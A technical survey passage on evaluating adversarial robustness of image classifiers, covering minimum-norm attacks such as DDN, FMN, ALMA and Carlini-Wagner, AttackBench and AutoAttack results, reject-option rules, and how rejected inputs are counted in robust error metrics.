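DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), the attack that paper introduces, keeps a current length ε for the perturbation instead of using c. At each step it moves a set distance along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the perturbation to length ε. It increases ε by 5% if the label is still correct and decreases it by 5% if the label is wrong.

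In the linear example, DDN starts with a perturbation of length 1 and crosses the boundary after 15 steps, at length 2.08. It then alternates between the two sides. Growing by 5% and then shrinking by 5% multiplies the length by 0.9975, so each successful perturbation is slightly shorter than the one before. By step 45, the attack has found one of length 2.002, compared with the true minimum of 2.

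FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) also adjusts ε during the run, but its loss is the difference between logits. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the remaining margin by the length of the gradient. In the linear example, the first estimate is 4/2 = 2, which is exactly right. FMN lets the perturbation be shorter than ε, whereas DDN always scales it to length ε, and FMN's adjustments to ε shrink as the run goes on. Unlike DDN, it also works for the l0, l1 and l-infinity norms.

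ALMA, from Rony and colleagues, keeps a penalty but changes its weight at every step of a single run. The weight rises while the label is correct and falls once the label is wrong. Without smoothing, the weight fluctuates, so ALMA averages each new value with earlier ones. On one MNIST image, this reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

ALMA also divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the result is 2/3. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the result at 2/3, so a distilled network's inflated logits would not change it.

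### How close the attacks come to the minimum

To judge how close an attack comes, researchers compare it with the best result from several. The DDN paper ran three attacks on three MNIST networks. One had ordinary training, one came from Madry and colleagues, who had trained it on adversarial examples, and one had trained on examples from DDN. These are the accuracies at an l2 budget of 1.5:

| Attack | Ordinary | Madry | DDN-trained |
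|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.8% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.1% | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| DDN | 45.2% | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| Closest result of the three | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |

The Madry network is marginally the most robust when measured with DeepFool alone, but it is 20 points behind the DDN-trained network when all three attacks are combined. Carlini-Wagner alone ranks the networks correctly but overstates the Madry network's accuracy by nearly 6 points.

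Even the combined figure was probably much too high. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* later reported a median distance of 1.23 for FMN on what appears to be the same Madry network. If perturbations of 1.23 or less are enough to fool the network on half the images, its accuracy at 1.5 can't be above 50%.

Cinà and colleagues made this kind of comparison systematic in AttackBench. They ran up to 42 implementations of l2 attacks on each of five CIFAR-10 networks, using all 10,000 test images, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. The benchmark wraps each network in code that counts passes and enforces a limit of 2,000. It keeps the closest adversarial example the attack found, whereas some implementations return the last one even if an earlier one was closer.

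AttackBench scores an attack by the area under its accuracy curve. Let A be that area, A* the area for the closest results that any attack found, and ρ the accuracy on clean images. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀, the smallest budget at which the combined attacks leave no image correct. The optimality score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

The score is 1 for an attack that matches the best result on every image and 0 for one that never succeeds within ε₀. For example, an attack on the five images might find distances that are all 20% too long: 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.6. With ε₀ at 3, A is 1.8 and A* is 1.6, so the score is 1.2/1.4, or 86%.

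The table gives l2 scores for three of the CIFAR-10 networks: one without a defence, one with adversarial training, and one whose defence obscures its gradients.

| Attack and library | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Obscured gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA, AdvLib | 98.9 | 98.4 | 37.6 |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 96.6 | 83.2 |
| FMN, original code | 97.6 | 96.4 | 83.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
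| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8 | 94.4 | 67.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.5 | 61.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ART | 84.8 | 68.8 | 58.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 84.4 | 69.3 |

On the undefended network, the choice of library matters far more than the choice between Carlini-Wagner and ALMA. The best Carlini-Wagner implementation is within 3 points of ALMA, while the best and worst Carlini-Wagner implementations differ by 31 points. Other attacks have the same problem, with Foolbox's version of FMN scoring only 66.2 on that network.

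The attacks' scores differ more on defended networks. ALMA does best on two of the networks in the table and worst on the third, so no single attack is a safe choice. On a fourth network, with a certified defence, no version of Carlini-Wagner scored above 60.3, while DDN reached 88.7. The limit of 2,000 passes puts Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage, since Cinà and colleagues had to shorten most implementations to fit. The scores are also relative to the best known result, so they don't fall when every attack misses the same nearby adversarial example.

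### Steps and defaults

The DDN paper shows how much larger the distances found by a short search can be. It compared a full Carlini-Wagner search with two versions limited to 100 steps, on 1,000 images from each dataset. The figures are mean distances for untargeted attacks, each of which succeeded on more than 99% of the images.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 values of c, up to 10,000 steps each | 1.40 | 0.154 | 0.469 |
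| Carlini-Wagner, 1 value of c, 100 steps | 1.59 | 0.173 | 0.986 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 4 values of c, 25 steps each | 1.74 | 0.192 | 1.581 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.46 | 0.150 | 0.383 |

On the two small datasets, the shortened searches increase the distance by 12% to 25%. On ImageNet they double or triple it, so someone who ran only the last version of Carlini-Wagner would conclude that the network was more than three times as robust as the full search found. The researchers also tuned the learning rate and c for the short versions on each dataset, so an untuned run could do worse. The full search on ImageNet took more than 35 hours, while DDN found closer examples in about ten minutes.

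The number of steps can matter even more on a robust network. The FMN paper used nine values of c with at most 250 steps for each, and measured a Carlini-Wagner median of 4.22 on the Madry network. The DDN paper used up to 10,000 steps for each value and measured a median of 2.11. At a budget of 3, the first median implies an accuracy above 50% and the second implies one below 50%. The FMN attack's median of 1.23 shows that even the longer search found distances well above the minimum.

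A library's short default runs can also affect benchmark scores. The TorchAttacks version of Carlini-Wagner stopped after about 400 of its 2,000 passes on AttackBench's undefended network, which probably contributed to its score of 65.3. A paper that reports a Carlini-Wagner distance therefore needs to state the library, the number of c values and the number of steps for each.

### AutoAttack and the fixed budget

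By 2026, the usual measure of an image classifier's adversarial accuracy is its accuracy at one fixed perturbation budget. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice for CIFAR classifiers without random components as testing with AutoAttack and reporting the result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Typical CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in l2.

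AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD, a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size. The other two are FAB, which searches for the nearest point on the boundary, and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. Running different attacks guards against the kind of error that DeepFool alone produced on the Madry network, and fixed settings make a weak configuration less likely.

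A fixed-budget attack can also produce a curve if it is run at different budgets. Cinà and colleagues did this by doubling or halving ε until they had one budget that succeeded and one that failed, then narrowing the gap between them. Targeted APGD matched ALMA's 98.9 on the undefended network, and plain APGD scored 95.8 on the network with obscured gradients, where the best Carlini-Wagner score was 79.0.

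Standard AutoAttack isn't enough to test some defences. Habibi and colleagues' network starts from random internal states, so they used a variant that averages gradients over 20 random draws. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) studied a classifier whose output can jump after a small change to the input. This makes ordinary gradients unreliable, so Wang also ran AutoAttack on several substitute models to find adversarial examples for the original classifier.

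The Carlini-Wagner attack remains a common baseline for new minimum-norm attacks, and five of the six general-purpose libraries in AttackBench include an l2 version. Its penalty is also easy to adapt. Rony and colleagues list several attacks that keep the penalty but replace the l2 norm with a measure of how different two images look to a person. A researcher can also change the other term. If the classifier can abstain, for example, the new term can require it to both accept the altered image and mislabel it.

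## Rejecting by confidence or by distance

Whether a classifier accepts an altered image depends on its rejection rule. Most rules compute a score for each input and compare it with a rejection threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons to reject an input. It may be ambiguous, because it lies where the model can't tell the classes apart, or novel, because it is unlike the training data. Low confidence and closeness to the decision boundary are signs of ambiguity, while distance from the training data is a sign of novelty. The paper lists adversarial examples among the novel inputs, but those found by a minimum-norm attack are also ambiguous, because the attack stops right at the decision boundary.

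### From a confidence threshold to a logit margin

The simplest score is the confidence. A threshold τ on the confidence is closely related to a threshold on the logit margin, the quantity that the Carlini-Wagner attack manipulates. With two classes, dividing the softmax formula through by the exponential of the winning logit gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)),

where m is the winning class's margin. Requiring p ≥ τ and solving for m gives

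m ≥ ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

The required margin is 2.20 at a threshold of 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99.

In the linear example, the margin changes by 2 per unit of distance. A confidence threshold of 0.9 therefore rejects every image within 1.10 of the boundary, and a threshold of 0.99 rejects every image within 2.30. The image with a clean margin of 4 lies at a distance of 2 and has a confidence of 0.982, so the classifier accepts it at a threshold of 0.9 but rejects it at 0.99, even without an attack.

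The width of this band depends on the scale of the logits. If the logits are 100 times larger, as in a distilled network, a threshold of 0.9 rejects only inputs within 0.011 of the boundary.

With more than two classes, the margin no longer determines the confidence, because it reflects only the strongest rival. The strongest rival adds exp(−m) to the denominator, and each of the others adds at most that much. For K classes,

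1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−m)) ≤ p ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

With K classes and a confidence threshold τ, acceptance requires a margin of at least ln(τ / (1 − τ)), and a margin of ln((K − 1)τ / (1 − τ)) is sufficient. At a threshold of 0.9, the necessary margin is 2.20 for any number of classes, and the sufficient margin is 4.39 for ten classes and 9.10 for a thousand.

With three classes and a threshold of 0.8, the necessary margin is 1.39 and the sufficient margin is 2.08. The cat photograph's margin of 2 falls between them. The network accepts the photograph because horse, the third class, has a logit of only 1. If horse also had a logit of 2, the margin would stay the same but the confidence would fall to 0.79, and the network would reject the photograph.

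In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) divided the second-highest class probability by the highest and rejected CIFAR-10 images for which this ratio exceeded 0.25. The ratio equals exp(−m), so the rule accepts an image exactly when its margin m is at least ln 4, or 1.39, regardless of the number of classes. It rejected 7.2% of unperturbed images.

### Confident mistakes

Lu and colleagues also measured how often the ratio rule rejects adversarial examples made by attacking the classifier together with a separate detection network. The rule rejected 63% of the examples from DeepFool, which had a mean confidence of 0.74, but only 5.5% of those from another l2 attack, which had a mean confidence of 0.97. Unperturbed images had a mean confidence of 0.95, so the rule was more likely to accept images from the second attack than unperturbed ones.

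Confidence can also be high for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Scaling an input up eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, where further scaling changes the logits at constant rates. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing for almost every starting input, so the confidence approaches 1.

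The linear model behaves the same way. An input 10 units past the boundary has a margin of 20, and its confidence is about two billionths short of 1. Hein and colleagues conclude that a reject option based on the classifier's output can't catch such inputs. They add that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded, although networks can still be confident about images of pure noise. An attacker with a small budget can't move an image far, so confident mistakes close to the original matter more for adversarial accuracy.

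Some methods change the confidence itself, either by training the network to give low confidence on attacked inputs (confidence-calibrated training) or by multiplying the confidence by a learned correction (rectified confidence).

### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier can instead reject inputs that lie too close to its decision boundary. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) made an adversarially trained classifier abstain whenever an input was within a distance γ of the boundary. In the two-class linear model, this rule is the same as a confidence threshold, and γ = 1.10 corresponds to τ = 0.9. In a deep network the two rules differ, and the distance rule comes with a guarantee.

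To state it, Laidlaw and Feizi give each image a signed distance, which is positive if the base classifier labels the image correctly and negative if it doesn't. Moving an image by ε changes its signed distance by at most ε. An accepted mistake must lie more than γ inside a wrong region, so its signed distance is below −γ. An attacker with budget ε can only get there from an image whose signed distance is below ε − γ. Let F(a) be the share of test images with a signed distance of at most a. Then

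- the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels or rejects is F(γ);
- the share of images that an attacker can turn into accepted mistakes is at most F(ε − γ).

In the earlier example, five images lie at distances 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 from the boundary. With a budget of 2.5 and no rejection, the attacker succeeds on four of them. With γ = 1.2, the attacker succeeds only on the two closest to the boundary, but the classifier also rejects the clean versions of both.

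If γ equals ε, the error on clean images becomes F(ε), the base classifier's error under attack, and the bound on accepted mistakes becomes F(0), that classifier's error on clean images. Laidlaw and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. Without rejection, their classifier got 22.9% of clean images wrong and 50.9% wrong under attack, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. With γ also at 8/255, it mislabelled or rejected 50.3% of clean images and made accepted mistakes on 11.7% under attack, well below the bound of 22.9%.

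Nobody can compute the exact distance to the decision boundary for a large network. Laidlaw and Feizi instead attack every incoming image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and returns the image to the allowed range after each step. If the attack changes the label within distance γ, the classifier abstains. Running the attack makes every prediction slow. It also weakens the guarantee, because the classifier accepts an image it should have rejected whenever the attack misses a nearby boundary.

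The logit margin is a substitute that takes much less computation. A network computes its logits as weighted sums of its features, the numbers produced by the layer before. Dividing the margin between two classes by the size of the difference between their weight vectors therefore gives a distance in feature space to the boundary between them, as in the linear example. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) tested whether the margin also tracks distance in pixel space. Across 32 adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between margin and distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and it was at least 0.68 for all but two. At 0.28, margin and distance put a pair of images in the same order about 64% of the time, and at 0.85 more than 92% of the time. The paper measured these correlations on ordinary test images and left specially crafted inputs to future work,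 so an attacker might still find images with a large margin that lie close to the boundary.

### Training a classifier to abstain

Laidlaw and Feizi's alternative, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains one network to do both jobs. The network has an extra class, "abstain", so it needs no attack at prediction time. On clean images the training loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which discourages abstaining. On attacked images the loss is low if either the correct class or the abstain class has a high probability. With p_y and p_a for these two probabilities, Laidlaw and Feizi tried

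- loss 1: −log(p_y + p_a);
- loss 2: (−log p_y)(−log p_a).

A weight λ multiplies the loss on attacked images, so raising λ makes the classifier abstain more. Another term penalises steep changes in the logit margin.

The attacks during training have to find accepted mistakes. Maximising either loss directly led to gradient masking, so Laidlaw and Feizi instead maximised the highest wrong-class logit minus the larger of the correct-class and abstain logits. This attack tended to find mistakes in narrow gaps between the correct region and the abstain region. A variant that ignores the abstain class at first and gradually includes it tended to find mistakes on the far side of the abstain region. A network trained against one attack was often weak against the other, so Laidlaw and Feizi chose between them at random when training on CIFAR-10.

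These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255:

| Classifier | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Accepted mistakes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Boundary distance, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Boundary distance, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, loss 1, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
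| CARL, loss 2, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, loss 2, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that CARL beats the boundary-distance rule, but the improvement on CIFAR-10 is small. With loss 2 and λ = 1/2, CARL labels 1.5 points more clean images correctly than the boundary rule at 4/255, and its rate of accepted mistakes is 1 point lower. The comparison somewhat understates CARL's advantage, because the last column for CARL counts a success by any of six attacks, while the boundary rule was tested only against PGD.

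On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, CARL cut accepted mistakes from 8.0% to 3.8% while still labelling 98.4% of clean images correctly. No CARL setting got below 3.4% there, but the boundary rule reached 0.0% by rejecting 7.7% of clean images.

### Distance from the training data

Confidence and boundary distance don't measure whether an input resembles the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure this in feature space. For each class c they average the features of the training images to get a centre μ_c. They also estimate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around these centres. With f(x) for the input's features, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

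D(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

and the classifier rejects inputs for which D is too large. The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to the usual spread. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to D in the first feature and 25 in the second. Lee and colleagues combine such distances from several layers. Deep neural rejection, another method, also draws on several layers.

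The minimum runs over all classes, whichever label the network gives. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version that ignores classes. That version detected adversarial examples about as well as Lee and colleagues' score, which suggests that their score doesn't measure confidence in the label. An image of a cat that the network labels "dog" can have a small D if its features look like those of an ordinary dog.

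The linear model shows which mistakes each score lets through. Suppose that the training images of each class cluster around a point 2 units from the boundary, one on either side, and that the second rule rejects anything more than 1.5 units from the nearer centre. The features here are simply the inputs. An attacker pushes an image straight across the boundary:

| Distance past the boundary | Confidence | Decision at τ = 0.9 | Distance to nearer centre | Decision at limit 1.5 |
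|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | reject | 2 | reject |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | reject | 1.2 | accept |
| 2 | 0.98 | accept | 0 | accept |
| 10 | 1.00 | accept | 8 | reject |

The confidence rule accepts the mistake far from the data, while the distance rule accepts the low-confidence mistake at the edge of the wrong class. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a way to combine rules, which is to reject an input if any rule rejects it. Here, the combination would still accept every mistake between 1.10 and 3.5 units past the boundary. It would also reject more clean inputs than either rule alone, up to 10% if each rejects 5%.

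An undefended network can make mistakes of this kind within a small perturbation budget. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, aiming each attack at both the label and the rejection score. Of the images that fooled the classifier, 99.4% got past a confidence rule and all got past a simplified Mahalanobis rule. Under either rule, a random clean image had a more suspicious score than a random attacked image more than 97% of the time.

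### Setting the threshold on clean inputs

Because confidence depends on the scale of the logits, researchers often choose what fraction of clean inputs to reject and derive the threshold from it. They compute the confidence on clean inputs held out of training and take the matching quantile. To reject 5% of clean inputs, for example, someone with 1,000 held-out images would set the threshold just above the 50th-lowest confidence. Training images would give too high a threshold, because networks tend to be more confident on them.

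A quantile threshold also removes the scaling problem in the two-class example. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes every confidence but not their order, so the same images fall below the threshold.

A single global threshold can reject some classes more often than others. If a network is less confident about cats than about ships, an overall rejection rate of 5% might come from rejecting 9% of cats and 1% of ships. A separate threshold for each predicted class corrects this but needs more data.

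Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each predicted class in their detector, which uses a second network to check the classifier's label. The score is 1 minus the probability that the second network gives to that label, so a high score is suspicious. They set aside 15% of the training images for calibration, grouped them by predicted class, and used the 95th percentile of each group's scores as the threshold. If a class had fewer than 20 images, they used the 95th percentile across all classes instead. Even with 20 images, only one lies above the 95th percentile, so a threshold from such a small group is imprecise. On test images from three datasets, the clean rejection rate averaged between 5.1% and 5.6%.

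### Why attacked inputs should not set the threshold

An attacker can respond to a threshold chosen to best separate clean images from attacked ones. A minimum-norm attack on the linear model produces images with a confidence of almost exactly 0.5, so a threshold of 0.55 would reject all of them and very few clean images. But 0.55 corresponds to a margin of only 0.20, and an attacker who knows the threshold can get past it by going 0.10 further. The perfect detection rate would reflect only where that one attack stops. If researchers instead set the threshold using clean inputs, they fix the fraction of clean images it rejects before running any attack, and can then test the same classifier against as many attacks as they like.

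*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) gives a similar reason: nobody knows in advance which attacks a deployed system will face. It describes a detector for altered images sent to models that handle both pictures and text, with a global threshold meant to reject 2% of clean images. However, attacked images still determine which internal features the detector counts. The standard single-layer version was much less accurate when tested on a different attack from the one used to choose those features.

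Lee and colleagues' score has the same weakness, because they use attacked images to decide how much weight each layer gets. For one network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, they fitted the weights to DeepFool images. The detector then ranked an image from a separate set of DeepFool images as more suspicious than a clean one 95.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they fitted the weights to images from the fast gradient sign method instead, the rate for DeepFool images fell to 72.2%.

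Attacked images can still be useful for training, as in CARL, provided that the threshold comes from clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their second network on attacks aimed at it. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, this cut the share of successful adversarial examples that got past the detector from 99.8% to 53.8%. But all the training attacks used the l-infinity norm. An l2 attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner that also targeted the detector got 95.6% of its adversarial examples through. Its l2 budget was 3.0, six times the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so the larger perturbations may explain part of that failure.

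## How rejected inputs are counted

A classifier that can abstain may accept an attacked image and label it correctly, accept it and label it wrongly, or reject it. If an attack on 1,000 images leaves 300 accepted and labeled correctly, 200 accepted and labeled wrongly, and 500 rejected, the measured accuracy depends on how the rejected images are counted.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Accuracy |
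|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among accepted inputs | 300 / 500 | 60% |
| Rejection counts as safe | (300 + 500) / 1,000 | 80% |
| Rejection counts as failure | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |

All three figures describe the same classifier under the same attack, so a reported accuracy means little without its counting rule.

### Which rule suits which use

Accuracy among accepted inputs is useful to someone who acts on the labels and has another way to handle rejected inputs. A clinician who receives labels from a chest X-ray system, for example, wants to know how often those labels are right. This accuracy is one minus the selective risk, measured on attacked images. It doesn't show how many images the classifier answered. A classifier that rejected 990 of 1,000 images and got the ten easiest right would score 100%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far therefore describe performance in this setting in terms of both prediction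 quality and the share of inputs decided.

Accuracy among accepted inputs can also fall without any new mistakes. Suppose a second attack produces the same 200 accepted mistakes but turns 200 of the 300 correct answers into rejections. This accuracy drops from 60% to 33%. Accuracy over all inputs stays at 80% if rejections count as safe, and drops from 30% to 10% if they count as failures.

Counting rejection as safe suits a system that loses nothing by refusing a suspicious input. For example, a malware author gains little if the scanner refuses the file. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), which proposed a contest in telling birds from bicycles, used this rule and let entrants abstain on every adversarial input. A classifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score under this rule alone, so the contest also required 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images. An entrant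 that met this requirement could still reject any image that showed signs of alteration.

Counting rejection as failure suits a system that has to act. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects an altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to choose a response, and a person may have to adjust the speed. Counting rejections as failures allows a direct comparison with classifiers that always answer, but it gives no credit for abstaining. Adding a rejection threshold to a fixed classifier can lower the score but never raise it, because every rejection replaces either a mistake, which already counted as a failure, or a correct answer.

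### A price for each rejection

The last two rules are the ends of a scale. Chow's loss, which *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) gives in a more general form, charges 1 for a mistake and a fixed cost t for a rejection. In the 1,000-image example, the average loss is

(200 + 500t) / 1,000.

If each rejection counts as a loss of t, the abstaining classifier's average loss is 0.2 at t = 0, which corresponds to the 80% accuracy, and 0.7 at t = 1, which corresponds to the 30%. A classifier that always answers and gets 400 of the 1,000 attacked images wrong has a loss of 0.4. It is better than the abstaining classifier only if t is above 0.4, so ranking the two requires choosing t.

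Some summary scores penalise rejection without stating the size of the penalty. Chen and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the share of clean images accepted and the accuracy on those images. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 84.8% of clean images correctly without a reject option. With a confidence threshold, it rejected 13.0% and classified 90.6% of the rest correctly. Per 100 images, mistakes fell from about 15 to 8 and correct answers from 85 to 79. The harmonic mean fell from 91.8% to 88.7%, so the network scored better without the threshold. Under the fixed-cost loss, using the threshold would be better for any t below about 0.53.

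### Free rejection of perturbed inputs

Many definitions for attacked classifiers charge for rejecting clean images but not for rejecting perturbed ones. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, state this explicitly for a method later published as generative adversarial training (GAT). With N test images, they report two numbers:

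- accuracy = (clean images accepted and labelled correctly) / N;
- error = (perturbed images accepted and labelled wrongly) / N.

In the 1,000-image example, the error is 20%. Applying the accuracy formula to the attacked images would give 30%, and the remaining 500 images count toward neither figure. Yin and colleagues treat the error as the proper measure on perturbed images because they consider a rejected image "properly handled". Rejecting a perturbed image therefore doesn't add to the error, even if the perturbation was too weak to fool the classifier.

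Chen and colleagues describe a single number that combines the two, taken from Tramèr's 2022 work. Their "robust error with detection" counts an image as an error if the classifier rejects or mislabels the clean version, or if any perturbation within the budget causes an accepted mistake. Suppose the classifier also rejects the clean versions of 50 of the 1,000 images, 20 of which are among the 200 accepted mistakes. The error is then 230 images, or 23%, and the accuracy is 77% instead of 80%.

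### Confidence-thresholded robust error

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, define a ratio whose denominator is easy to misread. With C(x) for the label, conf(x) for the confidence and y_n for the correct label of image x_n, their confidence-thresholded robust error is

RErr(τ) = Σ_n max 1[C(x_n + δ) ≠ y_n] / Σ_n max 1[conf(x_n + δ) ≥ τ].

The indicator 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both maxima are taken over perturbations δ within the budget, but the one in the numerator includes only those the classifier accepts. The numerator therefore counts images with at least one perturbed version that the classifier accepts and mislabels. The denominator counts images with at least one accepted version, whatever its label. At τ = 0 the classifier accepts every input, so the formula gives the ordinary error under attack.

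The formula's denominator includes every image whose clean version the classifier accepts, because the budget includes the perturbation of size zero. In the 1,000-image example, if the classifier accepts 990 of the clean images, the denominator is at least 990 and the error is between 20.0% and 20.2%. This is almost the same as if rejection counted as safe, because the 500 rejected adversarial images stay in the denominator through their clean versions. The formula can be misread as the error rate among accepted adversarial images, which would be 200/500, or 40%.

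An image can count in the denominator even if the classifier rejects its clean version. In the linear example with τ = 0.9, the classifier rejects everything within 1.10 of the boundary, including a clean image at a distance of 0.5. Moving that image 0.60 further from the boundary makes the classifier accept it with the right label. No attacker would choose this perturbation, but it is within a budget of 1, so the image counts in the denominator. An accepted mistake would need a perturbation of 1.60, which exceeds the budget, so the image adds nothing to the numerator and lowers the error.

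Stutz and colleagues limit this effect by choosing a threshold that rejects at most 1% of the clean images that the network labels correctly. The same formula could make a classifier that rejects half of all clean images look much better than it is.

They also specify how to combine attacks. For each image, they pool the results of all attacks and restarts and keep the adversarial example with the highest confidence. On SVHN, the most successful of 84 runs against their own network gave an error of 23.6%, while pooling all the runs gave 39.1%, because different runs succeeded on different images.

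### Charging for small perturbations

If rejecting a perturbed image is not counted as an error, a classifier can score well and still be unusable on slightly altered images. Chen and colleagues tested Stutz and colleagues' method on MNIST at an l-infinity budget of 0.4. It rejected only 1.8% of clean images, and its accuracy under this counting rule was 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the test images, they found a perturbation of at most 0.02 that made it reject the image.

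Their alternative makes rejection an error up to a chosen fraction α of the budget ε. The robust error with rejection, R(α), is the share of images for which at least one of these holds:

- some point within αε of the clean image makes the classifier reject or mislabel it;
- some point within ε is an accepted mistake.

At α = 0, rejection counts as an error only on the clean image, which gives the robust error with detection. At α = 1, rejecting any input within the perturbation budget counts as an error, so the formula gives the usual error under attack. If a classifier never rejects, α makes no difference.

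The five images from the linear example show how the error changes between these ends. The rejection threshold is 0.9 and the budget is 2.5.

| Distance to boundary | Nearest rejected point | Same, as a share of the budget | Nearest accepted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.76 | 4.10 |

The first two images are errors at every α. Each of the others becomes an error once α reaches its share in the third column. R(α) is therefore 40% at α = 0, 60% at 0.2, 80% at 0.5 and 100% at 1. Without a reject option, the same classifier has an error of 80% at this budget, so adding one halves the error if no rejections count as errors and raises it to 100% if they all do.

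Chen and colleagues report the whole curve because the right α depends on the application. The curve also gives the total loss for other ways of charging. Let ℓ(r) be the loss for rejecting an image at distance r from the original, starting at 1 for a clean image and never rising as r grows. Each image contributes the worst loss that an attacker can cause, which is 1 for an accepted mistake and ℓ(r) for a rejection. If ℓ falls to 0 at the full budget, the average over images is

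L = −∫₀¹ R(α) dℓ(αε).

If the loss for rejecting an input is 1 for perturbations up to size α₀ε and 0 for larger ones, L equals R(α₀). If that loss falls linearly from 1 to 0, L is the area under the curve. In the linear case, the first two images contribute 1 each and the others 0.84, 0.64 and 0.24, for an average of 0.74. The classifier that always answers has a loss of 0.8, so abstaining lowers the loss slightly.

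It is debatable whether the cost of a rejection should fall as the alteration grows. A car that can't read a sign has the same problem whether someone altered the sign a little or a lot. Chen and colleagues argue that a classifier can reasonably be expected to label a barely altered image, whereas rejection may be the best option for a heavily altered one. They acknowledge that the cost could also depend on the image itself, which their curve doesn't capture.

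### Two attacks for one error rate

A mislabelled point within αε is either a rejected point or an accepted mistake within ε. The definition of R(α) therefore reduces to two conditions, which Chen and colleagues test with separate attacks. The inner attack searches for a rejected point within αε, and the outer attack searches for an accepted mistake within ε. The image counts as an error if either attack succeeds.

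For a classifier with a confidence threshold, the inner attack minimises the highest class probability, which pushes the output towards uncertainty. The outer attack runs once for each wrong class and maximises that class's probability. The two searches can lead in opposite directions once an image has crossed the boundary, so one adversarial example can't serve for both. For the same reason, the outcomes of a single attack, like the 300, 200 and 500 above, can't give the worst case under every counting rule.

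A weak outer attack overstates accuracy along the whole curve, while a weak inner attack overstates it only for α above 0. The error from a weak inner attack can be large. Three inner attacks against the same MNIST classifier gave accuracies of 65.8%, 50.9% and 12.3% at α = 1, so Chen and colleagues combine the attacks.

### The attacker who wants refusals

An attacker who wants to disable a service, or to overload the people who handle its rejections, doesn't need a wrong label. In the linear example with τ = 0.9, a perturbation of only 0.90 causes the image at distance 2 to be rejected. Changing its label takes 2, and getting a wrong label accepted takes 3.10. If rejection counts as safe, causing one doesn't count as a successful attack. If it counts as failure, the relevant distance is less than half the distance that a perfect Carlini-Wagner search would return.

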